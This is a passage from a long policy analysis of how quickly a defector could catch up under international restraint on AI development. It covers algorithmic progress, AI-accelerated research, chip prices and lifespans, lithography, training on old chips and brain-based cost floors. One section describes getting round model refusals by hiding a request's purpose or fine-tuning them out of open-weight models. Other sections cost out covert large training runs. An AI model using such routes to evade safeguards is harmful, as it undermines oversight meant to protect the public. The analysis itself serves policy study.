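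A defector who wants to match a frontier model would gain a lot from scale-dependent improvements, because that model would be large. But someone has to discover the improvements first, and the two main examples differ in how much compute that takes. The Transformer's advantage was already sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tiny run, so researchers under a cap could still have seen it. But researchers limited to runs of 10²⁰ FLOP would have had almost no reason to adopt the Chinchilla rule.

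### How much computing researchers need

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much computing such discoveries had taken. The paper lists 36 innovations in text-prediction training used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments, where it gave enough detail, and noted the speed of the hardware.

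Many of the innovations needed little compute. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips that are now obsolete. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Their inventors only had to check that the answers matched, although some needed many chips for the test. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 would still have been possible under either of two limits: the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or eight Nvidia H100 chips.

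Algorithmic innovations are requiring more compute, however. Among those that needed significant compute, the total FLOP grew by 2.5× a year and the speed of the hardware used by 2.1×, both faster than hardware prices fell. If these trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation of this kind would need 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, even though they are a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train the best models in 2025.

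These figures omit some of the compute that research uses. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and later teams often do the compute-intensive work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. But researchers with little compute would stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for ideas that they could test with less. Barnett also gives every innovation equal weight. Since Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, a cap that blocked half of the innovations could have removed almost none of the gain or a large part of it, depending on which ones it blocked.

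Barnett's list also gives some idea of the value of open research. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett counted in DeepSeek-V3. This count probably understates the company's dependence on outsiders, because developers tend to cite their own work. A defector working alone could use research published before the restraint period, but would have to replace the research that others would otherwise have published during it.

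Sanderson, Foley and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion about small-scale research in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They divided published advances into compute-dependent ones, which should help mainly in large models, and compute-independent ones, which should help at any size, and tested examples of both. The compute-independent advances improved performance at every size tested. Rotary position encoding and layer normalisation, for instance, each gave a compute saving of about 1.7×. The compute-dependent advances, all of which changed the attention mechanism (the part of a Transformer that draws on earlier text), either did nothing for the small model or made it slightly worse. Sanderson and colleagues estimated that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers had given a compute saving of 20× to 50× at about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

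Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which summarizes this work, notes that DeepSeek's most valuable innovations were compute-dependent. It also claims that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the article replied that researchers first developed all three of the largest advances at tiny scale, although later versions probably drew on bigger experiments. The commenter added that the tests could not establish whether any gain depends on compute.

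The Transformer fits both accounts, because its inventors needed little compute to discover it, but later developers needed a lot to get most of its value. A cap is therefore unlikely to stop invention, and would do more to slow efforts to find out which inventions are worth using. Small tests may lead researchers to favour a trick, such as data filtering, that fails in large models, or to discard one that would have become valuable later. A defector who relied on untested methods for one large, secret run would risk an expensive failure.

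### A much cheaper kind of AI

All this evidence concerns improvements to language models. Byrnes, whose breakdown of the GPT-2 savings appeared earlier, thinks a different kind of AI is the larger danger to a cap. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) revisits an old scenario, associated with the early AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a small team with very little compute builds an unimpressive system that becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. On this view, the catch-up rate for language models might be slow for decades and then stop mattering because someone finds a method that needs a tiny fraction of the compute.

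A much more powerful AI method could remain undiscovered for a long time if it is very different from current ones, because most AI companies search close to the methods they already use. One objection is that someone would already have found such a method, and in *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear suddenly, many years after they first became possible. Some inventions do appear that late, however. The "torpedo" baseball bat, which attracted wide attention in 2025, needed no new technology, and neither did wheels on suitcases. These examples are weak evidence about AI, since no large industry was searching for a better bat.

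A commenter on the post argued for a slower transition than Byrnes expects. If a new approach had to pass through many partial successes first, governments would have some warning and could revise the cap. The history of the Transformer partly supports both views. A few people developed it on one machine, and its advantage was noticeable even in the smallest experiments. But at that size it cut training costs by a factor of about six, and reached savings in the hundreds only after developers had scaled it up for years. A method that arrived complete and thousands of times cheaper would be unprecedented in language modelling, but the field's few decades of research offer only modest reassurance about a restraint period lasting centuries.

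### AI systems as researchers

A shortage of skilled people partly limited past research, and AI systems are beginning to ease that shortage. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had access to internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. It spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

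The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1× to 2.9×, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4×. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's confidence interval as about 1.3× to 3×. He notes that Anthropic's released models would also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but its unreleased models would not. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. This suggests that unpublished methods would help latecomers considerably.

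METR measured progress at the frontier, not the catch-up rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the result implies for algorithms. Capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If capability advances twice as fast while compute grows as before, efficiency must be improving more than twice as fast, and Cotra puts the factor at 2 to 3. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are equally important, so that

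pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

On that assumption, progressing 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much research labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12 times.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of a cap's effect. Suppose AI systems increased research labour tenfold but governments cut the compute available for experiments to a hundredth. The pace of progress would fall to √(10 × 0.01), or about 0.32, of its previous level, and an annual gain of 3× would become 3^0.32, or about 1.4×. If experiments continued without limits, the extra labour would raise the pace by a factor of about 3.2, and 3× a year would become more than 30× until better ideas grew scarcer. Automated research therefore greatly widens the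 difference between the two kinds of restraint. The formula treats labour and experiments as equally important only for convenience, and judging by Barnett's list, some useful ideas may need very little compute.

### When new systems refuse and old ones do not

Under restraint on use, AI systems would help legitimate developers train models more efficiently but refuse to help defectors. Defectors could get around these refusals by hiding their purpose, since a request to make a small training run faster looks much the same whoever sends it. They could also read whatever the legitimate developers published. Under restraint on development, governments could require AI systems to refuse to help anyone make training more efficient. The systems would then not need to judge each user's intentions, and defectors would have less new research to read.

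Older models with published weights would remain available under both arrangements, and users could fine-tune away their refusals. A defector would not need to train anything if such a model were already good enough for the barred project. A weaker model could still do research for the defector, and refusals by newer, more capable models would deny the defector only the help they could give beyond what the old one could. Once the weights of a model able to increase research labour tenfold were public, anyone with enough chips to run it could use it throughout the restraint period.

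Such help would not let a small group match the pace of a large industry. If a group had 1% of a leading company's researchers and 0.1% of its compute for experiments, and an old open model made its staff ten times as productive, Cotra's formula would put its pace at √(0.01 × 10 × 0.001), or a hundredth of the company's. If the company's algorithms improved 3× a year, the group's would improve by about 1%. With the same help, a state with a tenth of the researchers and a hundredth of the compute would reach a tenth of the company's pace and improve its algorithms by about 12% a year. Repeating known results is easier than inventing new ones, so either could do better at first by working through published ideas that had never been fully tested. After that, a defector's own research would matter much less than the research others kept publishing.

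### Likely rates under each kind of restraint

Under restraint on use, a reasonable range for algorithmic progress in the first decade or two is 3× to 20× a year. The lower end is the traditional estimate, with little acceleration from AI. If AI sped up that traditional rate by Lorica's range of 1.1× to 2.9×, 3× a year would become 3.3× to 24× (3^1.1 to 3^2.9). This assumes that latecomers share in faster progress at the frontier, as they would if developers kept publishing or could not keep their methods secret.

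A cap on training compute that left research legal would probably reduce the rate of algorithmic improvement to between 1.3× and 2.5× a year. The low end matches the gains in method and data since the Transformer, and the rate of 1.9× at fixed compute is within the range. At the high end, AI systems would double the pace of improvement seen in the NanoGPT speedrun, so two years of gains at 1.6× a year would take one year, for a rate of about 2.6×. If governments also stopped most research on training efficiency, or at least its publication, the plausible range would be 1× to 1.3×, and progress would come mainly from covert work and advances in neighbouring fields.

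| Restraint | Fall in compute needed per year | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| On use | 3× to 20× | 2 to 6 years |
| On development, with research still open | 1.3× to 2.5× | 8 to 26 years |
| On development, with most research stopped | 1× to 1.3× | 26 years or more |

These ranges are judgements from thin evidence. They exclude one-time savings from distilling existing models, which could make the first few years faster. None of the rates would hold for centuries. Until recently, developers made up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. If the amount of research instead stayed constant, the first doubling of efficiency took one year, and each later doubling took twice as much work as the one before, seven doublings would take 127 years and give a total gain of 128×. A steady 1.3× a year would give a gain of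 more than a hundred trillion times over the same period.

The ranges also assume gradual progress, but a new design could suddenly lower the requirement at any point. In the revised version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a saving of about 350× at the scale of 2023 to the Transformer. Gradual progress at 1.3× a year would take 22 years to save as much. Only one such change occurred in the 11 years they studied, which is too few to estimate how often another would come, though the wait should be longer with fewer researchers and less compute.

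## The price and supply of chips over decades

The computing cost of a training run is the number of FLOP it requires multiplied by the price per FLOP. Better methods survive a halt in research because anyone can keep a copy of a paper, but chips wear out, and cheap new ones exist only as long as a few very expensive factories keep making them. A defector's costs in the fortieth year of restraint therefore depend on what has happened to the chip industry by then.

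### The recent trend and the memory shortage

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49× as much computing performance each year as the year before (90% confidence interval 1.36× to 1.66×), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the chips sold in each quarter and divided it by what buyers paid, in constant dollars. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the money went on Nvidia's H100, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the next generation, Blackwell.

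Three years of data that include one big jump are a poor basis for forecasting decades. The same institute's earlier *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman 2024) gave a lower estimate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025, however, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which also works out at 1.49× a year, though that comparison covers only two chips from one company. Over twenty years, 1.49× a year gives a 2,900-fold improvement, compared with 190-fold at 1.3× a year.

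Epoch AI's sales data stop at the end of 2025, so they don't cover the 2026 memory shortage. AI data centres have bought so much memory that other devices have become more expensive. The market research firm IDC expects the average phone to cost 28.7% more in 2026 than in 2025, and PC prices rose about 20% in the first three quarters, according to 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026). IDC does not expect the shortage to ease until late 2028, according to Hunt's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026).

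A 30% price rise cancels about one year of progress at the slower long-run rate, so even a severe shortage makes little difference over decades. But a shortage can raise the price of computing for a few years. Restraint on development could ease such a shortage and help defectors at first, because if AI companies stopped ordering chips, the memory they now buy would go to everyone else.

### If chips keep improving for ordinary uses

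A cap on training would not necessarily end demand for faster phones, games and scientific simulations, so chips could keep improving. If the restraint applied only to how chips are used, AI chips would keep improving too. Either way, a defector could buy the same hardware as everyone else.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP can illustrate the prices. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the largest run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training compute growing 5× a year, which would put the largest run at about 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. If restraint began then and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.3 each year, matching the 2026 frontier would take 10²⁶ FLOP after nine years.

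An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training never uses all of that: Meta got about 38% of the peak when it trained its largest Llama 3 model, according to Tom's Hardware. At 40%, one H100 does about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep 8,000 of them busy for a year. At the 2025 price of $26,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $210 million. If algorithms made no further progress but price-performance improved 1.3× a year, the chips for the same run would cost about $1.1 million after twenty years. At 1.49× a year, they would cost about $70,000. Physical limits on computing would eventually end the decline, but probably not within those twenty years.

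Chips made for ordinary uses are less suited to training than data-centre chips, mainly because they have less memory and slower connections to one another. An article in Fortune (2025) describes networks that pool idle graphics processors in homes, offices and universities, and notes that these can be slower than a single cluster but are less disrupted when some machines fail. Pooling would raise the defector's costs, perhaps by a large factor. At these rates of improvement, though, a tenfold increase would be offset in only six to nine years.

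### If AI chip sales shrink

If governments capped training and AI companies bought far fewer chips, makers would have less money for research and less practice in production. Engineers often describe the effect of practice with a learning curve, a pattern that Theodore Wright reported for aircraft in 1936. The cost of one unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

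cost = starting cost × (cumulative output ÷ starting cumulative output)^(−b)

The exponent b sets the speed of learning, and each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b).

Epoch AI's two trends give a rough value for b. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If cumulative output grows at the same pace and the cost of computing falls by a factor of 1.49 a year, then 2.5^b = 1.49, and b is about 0.435. Each doubling of cumulative output would then make computing about 26% cheaper.

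When sales grow 2.5× a year, the latest year's output makes up 60% of everything ever sold. If sales then stayed at that level, cumulative output would grow sevenfold in ten years (1 + 10 × 0.6), and a dollar would buy 2.3 times as much computing (7^0.435). If sales dropped to a tenth of that level, cumulative output would grow only 1.6-fold, and a dollar would buy 1.2 times as much.

| AI chip sales after restraint begins | Gain in price-performance after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
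|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the last year's level | 2.3× | 4.5× | 6.0× |
| Fall to a tenth of that level | 1.2× | 1.8× | 2.3× |

If sales had kept growing, the gain after ten years would have been 54×. In this model, ending the growth in sales removes most of that gain, and shrinking the market reduces it by comparatively little more.

The calculation probably exaggerates the slowdown. Lower prices also increase sales, which explains some of the correlation behind b. AI chips share factories and machines with other products. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* points out that the first customers for the most advanced chipmaking machines mainly wanted smartphone chips, and people would go on buying phones. It is less clear whether phone sales alone could pay for progress. A commentary in Fortune (2025) on what would follow a fading AI boom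 suggests that advanced chipmaking could become unsustainable, with each new technology costing more and delivering less.

A collapse in demand would also make chips cheaper for a while, and a defector with money and foresight would buy them then. Nvidia earns a high margin on each sale. On Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, largely because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays to have it made. If its customers disappeared, Nvidia would have to give up some of its margin, and AI companies would sell off chips they no longer needed.

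### If advanced production stops

If no new chips were made, a defector would have to rely on existing ones. Based on Epoch AI's sales figures, the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 had the combined computing power of about 22 million H100s. The total is larger now, and the largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

Data-centre owners usually retire chips long before they break. Epoch AI found that recent designs were last used for a frontier model a median of 3.9 years after their release. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that old chips stop being worth their electricity because newer ones do so much more work per watt. If no newer chips came out, owners would run the old ones until they failed.

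Evidence on failures is patchy. The best comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 graphics processors. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, analysed more than 100,000 processor-years and found that reliability depended on how well the processors shed heat. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads off the survival rates for the coolest part of the machine, where more than 95% of the processors lasted three years. After six years, more than 90% of those nearest the cold air were still working, as were more than 60% of those furthest from it.

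*GATE* takes a much shorter average time to failure, 2.8 years, from the same study, and so assumes that 30% of the stock fails each year. That rate looks too high for a mature product. Titan's operators had to rework the circuit boards, and the replacements they installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer than the originals.

Among newer chips, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Tom's Hardware extrapolates this to faults in about 9% of the chips a year. But a fault that interrupts training does not necessarily destroy the chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,168 recent Nvidia processors. Staff could clear many serious errors with a reset or a reboot, and the machines were available 99.5% of the time.

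Some people in the industry expect chips to have shorter lives. An unnamed Google architect estimated that they last three years at most under heavy use, and Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* also argues that heat and electrical stress wear them out quickly. Goedecke cites contrary evidence from two companies. Google says it has eight-year-old chips running at full load, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, a chip introduced in 2020.

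| Basis | Loss per year | Left after 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan's best-cooled processors | 1.7% | 84% | 59% | 42% |
| Meta's interruptions, if each one destroyed a chip | 9% | 39% | 6% | 0.9% |
| *GATE* | 26% | 5% | 0.01% | almost none |

The top row is too optimistic for long periods because it assumes that a chip is no more likely to fail in its fortieth year than in its fourth. The middle row is a reasonable guess for chips in steady use. At that rate, the original 22 million chips would take 84 years to fall below 8,000, the number needed for the 10²⁶ FLOP run. At *GATE*'s rate, they would take 26 years. No defector would have all of them, but one who began with 1% of the stock would have at least 8,000 for 35 years at the middle rate and for 11 years at *GATE*'s. Because heat causes much of the damage, chips in a cool warehouse should outlast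 those in use, although nobody can be sure how well they would keep for half a century.

Better algorithms can outpace this decay. If 9% of the chips fail each year while the compute needed for a frontier-equivalent model falls by a factor of 1.3, the number of such models the surviving chips can train grows by 18% a year (0.91 × 1.3 = 1.18). The two effects cancel out if algorithms improve by about 1.1× a year. Ending production would therefore reduce the world's capacity for defection only if research on training efficiency nearly stopped too, or if chips fail about as fast as *GATE* assumes.

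### How long other countries need to rebuild the industry

The chip supply chain is so narrow that production could conceivably stop by agreement, or a few countries could stop supplying everyone else. The hardest step to reproduce is lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer to mark out the circuits. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Each has more than 100,000 components and costs over $200 million. An older kind of machine, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), focuses the light through a film of water and costs nearly $90 million. ASML has about 98.7% of that market as well. By exposing each wafer several times, chipmakers can use DUV machines to make chips of the 7-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips), which entered production in 2018.

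Advanced factories, or fabs, are a second bottleneck, because owning the machines is not enough to make working chips cheaply. AI chips also need very fast memory, which only a few companies produce.

China's attempt to replace ASML is the best guide to how long these obstacles last. By July 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai had reportedly begun making immersion DUV machines. It planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027, while ASML installs about 130 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Many important parts still come from Japan. The first machines are going to chipmakers for testing, and neither the manufacturer nor its customers have published any results.

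EUV is much further off. A prototype in Shenzhen, finished in early 2025, produces EUV light but has made no chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that a Chinese start-up showed a 15-watt light source in October 2026. The light sources in ASML's production machines deliver about 600 watts. The start-up promises a commercial product in three to five years, but experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. The bank UBS agrees with them, according to *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (TrendForce, 2026).

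The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its estimates on how long the same steps took ASML and its customers. The EUV effort began in earnest with an American consortium in 1997, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC sold the first 5-nanometre chips made with EUV 23 years later, in 2020. If China takes as long, it will reach that point in 2038 or 2044, depending on whether its effort began in 2015 or 2021. Matching the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 gives 2037 to 2039. The same methods give 2032 to 2038 for DUV machines good enough for large-scale 7-nanometre production. The group made these forecasts before the July reports, but five untested machines are consistent with them. UBS's forecast of two to five years for DUV is for a less demanding milestone, building the machines in quantity.

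Both methods rely on a single precedent. China could go faster than ASML did because it knows which approach worked. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin droplets, and China doesn't need to repeat that. AI systems may also speed up the engineering. China could also go slower, because its suppliers of lenses, lasers and light-sensitive chemicals are far less experienced than ASML's were.

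A delay of 10 to 20 years would matter a lot to a treaty meant to last that long, but it is short compared with a restraint period of centuries. China will probably have removed the bottleneck before most of that period has passed. After that, a ban on advanced chips would need the consent of at least two countries with complete chip industries.

Rebuilding the industry after a long halt would be harder than copying it now. People involved in the Shenzhen project said it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees, and forty years after the last machine was built, there would be none to hire. ASML could also afford its long development only because TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it, expecting to sell the chips. A state rebuilding in secret would have no such customers. However, the machines might survive. Chinese chipmakers already keep old ASML equipment running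 with grey-market parts and outside engineers, and the draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips, partly because the equipment can keep producing chips for years.

### A large training run on old chips

A state may not need advanced chips if it has enough electricity and time. The table below compares the 10²⁶ FLOP run on five generations of Nvidia chips. The speeds and power ratings come from Nvidia's specifications. The calculation assumes a year-long run at 40% of peak speed, servers and cooling that double the power the chips draw, and electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

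| Chip | Year | Manufacturing generation | Chips needed | Power | Electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm class | 8,000 | 11 MW | $10 million |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 25,000 | 20 MW | $18 million |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 63,000 | 38 MW | $33 million |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 420,000 | 210 MW | $190 million |
| K20X (used in Titan) | 2012 | 28 nm | 2 million | 940 MW | $830 million |

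Electricity is affordable, since even the P100s would draw only about a fifth as much power as the largest AI data centres do now. The chips cost more. At their original prices, adjusted for inflation, the A100s would cost about $325 million and the P100s about $3.3 billion, compared with $210 million for H100s.

The run needs less than a sixth as many V100s as P100s, although the two chips are made by nearly the same process. Nvidia had added circuits to the V100 that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and training consists mostly of such multiplication. A state with old factories could copy this improvement because it was in the chip's design. If such circuits helped a 28-nanometre chip as much as they helped the V100, the run would need about 300,000 chips and 170 megawatts, instead of the 2 million chips and 940 megawatts it would need with Titan's chips. China's new DUV machines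 reportedly print 28-nanometre features in a single exposure.

The amount of silicon is modest as well. About 60 chips as large as the V100 fit on a standard wafer. If half of them worked, 63,000 chips would take about 2,100 wafers, a few weeks' output for a small fab. Yields could be much worse, because a large chip is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that the best process at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, works for phone processors but would yield too few of the much larger chips for data centres. A state with this problem could make many small chips instead, but they would need more wiring between them.

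Coordinating so many chips is the weakest point of the plan. Meta's run on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. If P100s failed equally often, 420,000 of them would interrupt training every seven minutes, so the software would have to keep training without the failed chips. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems need 5% to 20% spare capacity even with today's hardware. Old chips also have less memory, which means splitting the model into more pieces and sending more data between them. If these problems halved the useful speed, the chip counts in the table would double.

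A defector that spreads a training run over three years instead of one needs a third as many chips. A run in the first years of restraint, before methods improved, would need more computation. At 10²⁷ FLOP, a one-year run would take 630,000 V100-type chips and 380 megawatts, which a medium-sized power station could supply. A state able to make 12-nanometre chips could plausibly carry out such a run if it could also make or buy the fast memory the chips need. Most states cannot make such chips today and would have to start with stockpiled or second-hand ones.

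## How low the cost could eventually go

None of the yearly rates described so far could continue for a century. If the compute needed for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run fell by a factor of 3 every year, the run would take less than one arithmetic operation after 57 years. The compute needed to train any given capability must have a floor above that. If the restraint lasts for centuries, this floor matters more than the rate of the fall, because even slow progress would eventually come close to it.

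### How long the room for improvement would last

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, estimates how much AI could still improve. Better software, including better data, could make each unit of compute about 12 orders of magnitude more productive, with a range of 9 to 15. Chips could improve by about 2 orders of magnitude with present technology, and by about 6 if they approached a physical limit on the energy that computing needs. At a steady rate,

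years until the limit = orders of magnitude available ÷ log₁₀(yearly factor)

At 3× a year, 12 orders of magnitude of software improvement would take about 25 years (12 ÷ 0.477). At 1.49× a year, 6 orders of magnitude of chip improvement would take about 35 years. The slower rates in the table are the earlier estimates for research at fixed compute (1.9×) and for the bottom of the range under a cap on training (1.3×).

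| Room in software | At 3× a year | At 1.9× a year | At 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 orders of magnitude | 19 years | 32 years | 79 years |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 25 years | 43 years | 105 years |
| 15 orders of magnitude | 31 years | 54 years | 132 years |

Even the longest of these periods is shorter than the proposed reflection, although progress would probably slow down as the limit approached.

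### Counting the brain's operations

Forethought's software estimate starts from human learning, which shows that a certain amount of computation is enough to produce an expert. That amount depends on how much computation the brain does. Carlsmith investigated this for the funder Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), consulting more than 30 experts.

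Carlsmith puts the most trust in counting signals. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. A typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks reproducing the brain changes that store learning would plausibly fit in the same range, but is much less sure of this.

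A separate method takes the computation used by image-recognition programs that do part of the visual cortex's job and scales it up to the whole brain. It gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though some of its inputs are close to guesses. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

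These are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum could be lower. Carlsmith compares them to a count of the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to build a bridge but not the fewest that would work. Carlsmith also finds the arguments for a figure below the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ range more convincing than the arguments for one above it. For example, many neurons may duplicate each other's work, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch.

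### The price of a human lifetime of learning

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so by the age of 30 a person's brain has done the equivalent of

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, one chip would take 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 690,000 hours, to perform 10²⁴ operations, and a thousand chips would take 29 days. At $3 per chip-hour, the price in Karpathy's January 2026 GPT-2 record, this would cost about $2.1 million. A 10²⁷ FLOP run, roughly the largest expected by the end of 2026, would cost a thousand times more.

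The price moves in step with the estimate of the brain's speed:

| Brain's computing speed | FLOP in 30 years | Cost on H100s at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² | $21,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ | $2.1 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ | $210 million |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 10³⁰ | $2.1 trillion |

At current chip prices, a training run at the top of Carlsmith's main range would still be too expensive for most small groups, while one at the bottom would cost less than a used car.

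### Whether the brain is a fair guide

Present methods learn much less efficiently than people do. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, more than two human lifetimes by this count, and could not do most of an expert's work. In a 2020 draft report that Epoch AI has summarized, Ajeya Cotra raised the lifetime figure to a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP, which would cost $21 billion, and gave it only 5% of the weight in a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. One reason was that machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. But Cotra was estimating the compute that AI would need with 2020 methods, whereas a cost floor depends on the best methods that anyone could ever find.

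A more serious objection is that a newborn brain does not start from random values. Evolution shaped its structure and its ways of learning, and Cotra's report estimates that all the nervous systems in that history performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If developers had to repeat that search, none could afford to train a model.

However, evolution passes its results on through the genome, which holds roughly 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Whoever discovered an equally good learning algorithm could publish it in a file of that size, and later developers would pay only for the lifetime of learning. The discovery might be extremely hard, and restraint on development could prevent it. One form it could take is Byrnes's undiscovered, much cheaper kind of AI. In a discussion of the LessWrong essay *Brain Efficiency*, its author argued that about 1,000 graphics processors could already train a brain-sized model,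 and that only knowledge of the brain's algorithms is missing.

A lifetime of learning also produces only one specialist, whereas a frontier model knows something about nearly every field. If a thousand specialisms each took a separate lifetime, the total would be 10²⁷ FLOP, at least as much as the largest current runs use. The true figure should be much lower, because specialists share most of what they learn, such as language and basic reasoning. A defector could also skip the fields that a barred project does not need.

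### Learning more efficiently than people

Human learning is probably far from the best possible. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, lists seven ways in which an AI system could improve on it:

| Source of improvement | Gain in learning efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data for a learner of a given size | 10× to 100,000× |
| Less time spent on irrelevant material | 3× to 10× |
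| Better teaching material | 3× to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× to 100× |
| Combining the traits of the ablest people | 3× to 10× |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3× to 30× |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3× to 10× |

These gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Forethought's note on physical limits then adds 5 orders of magnitude for the gap between human learning and GPT-6, which gives the range of 9 to 15.

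That gap is based on an early 2025 assumption that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP. GPT-6 has since come out, and the growth trend suggests that the largest runs at the time used closer to 10²⁷. If GPT-6 used no more than that, the gap is at most 3 orders of magnitude and the range is about 7 to 13.

A bigger difficulty in using these figures to predict a defector's costs is that they measure how much more capable a model could become with the same compute, while a defector wants the same capability with less compute. A reduction of twelve orders of magnitude from 10²⁹ FLOP would leave 10¹⁷ FLOP, which the brain performs in less than two minutes on Carlsmith's estimate and which is implausibly little for training an expert. Davidson and Houlden themselves think the possible reduction in compute could be much smaller than these figures, because training eventually meets hard limits.

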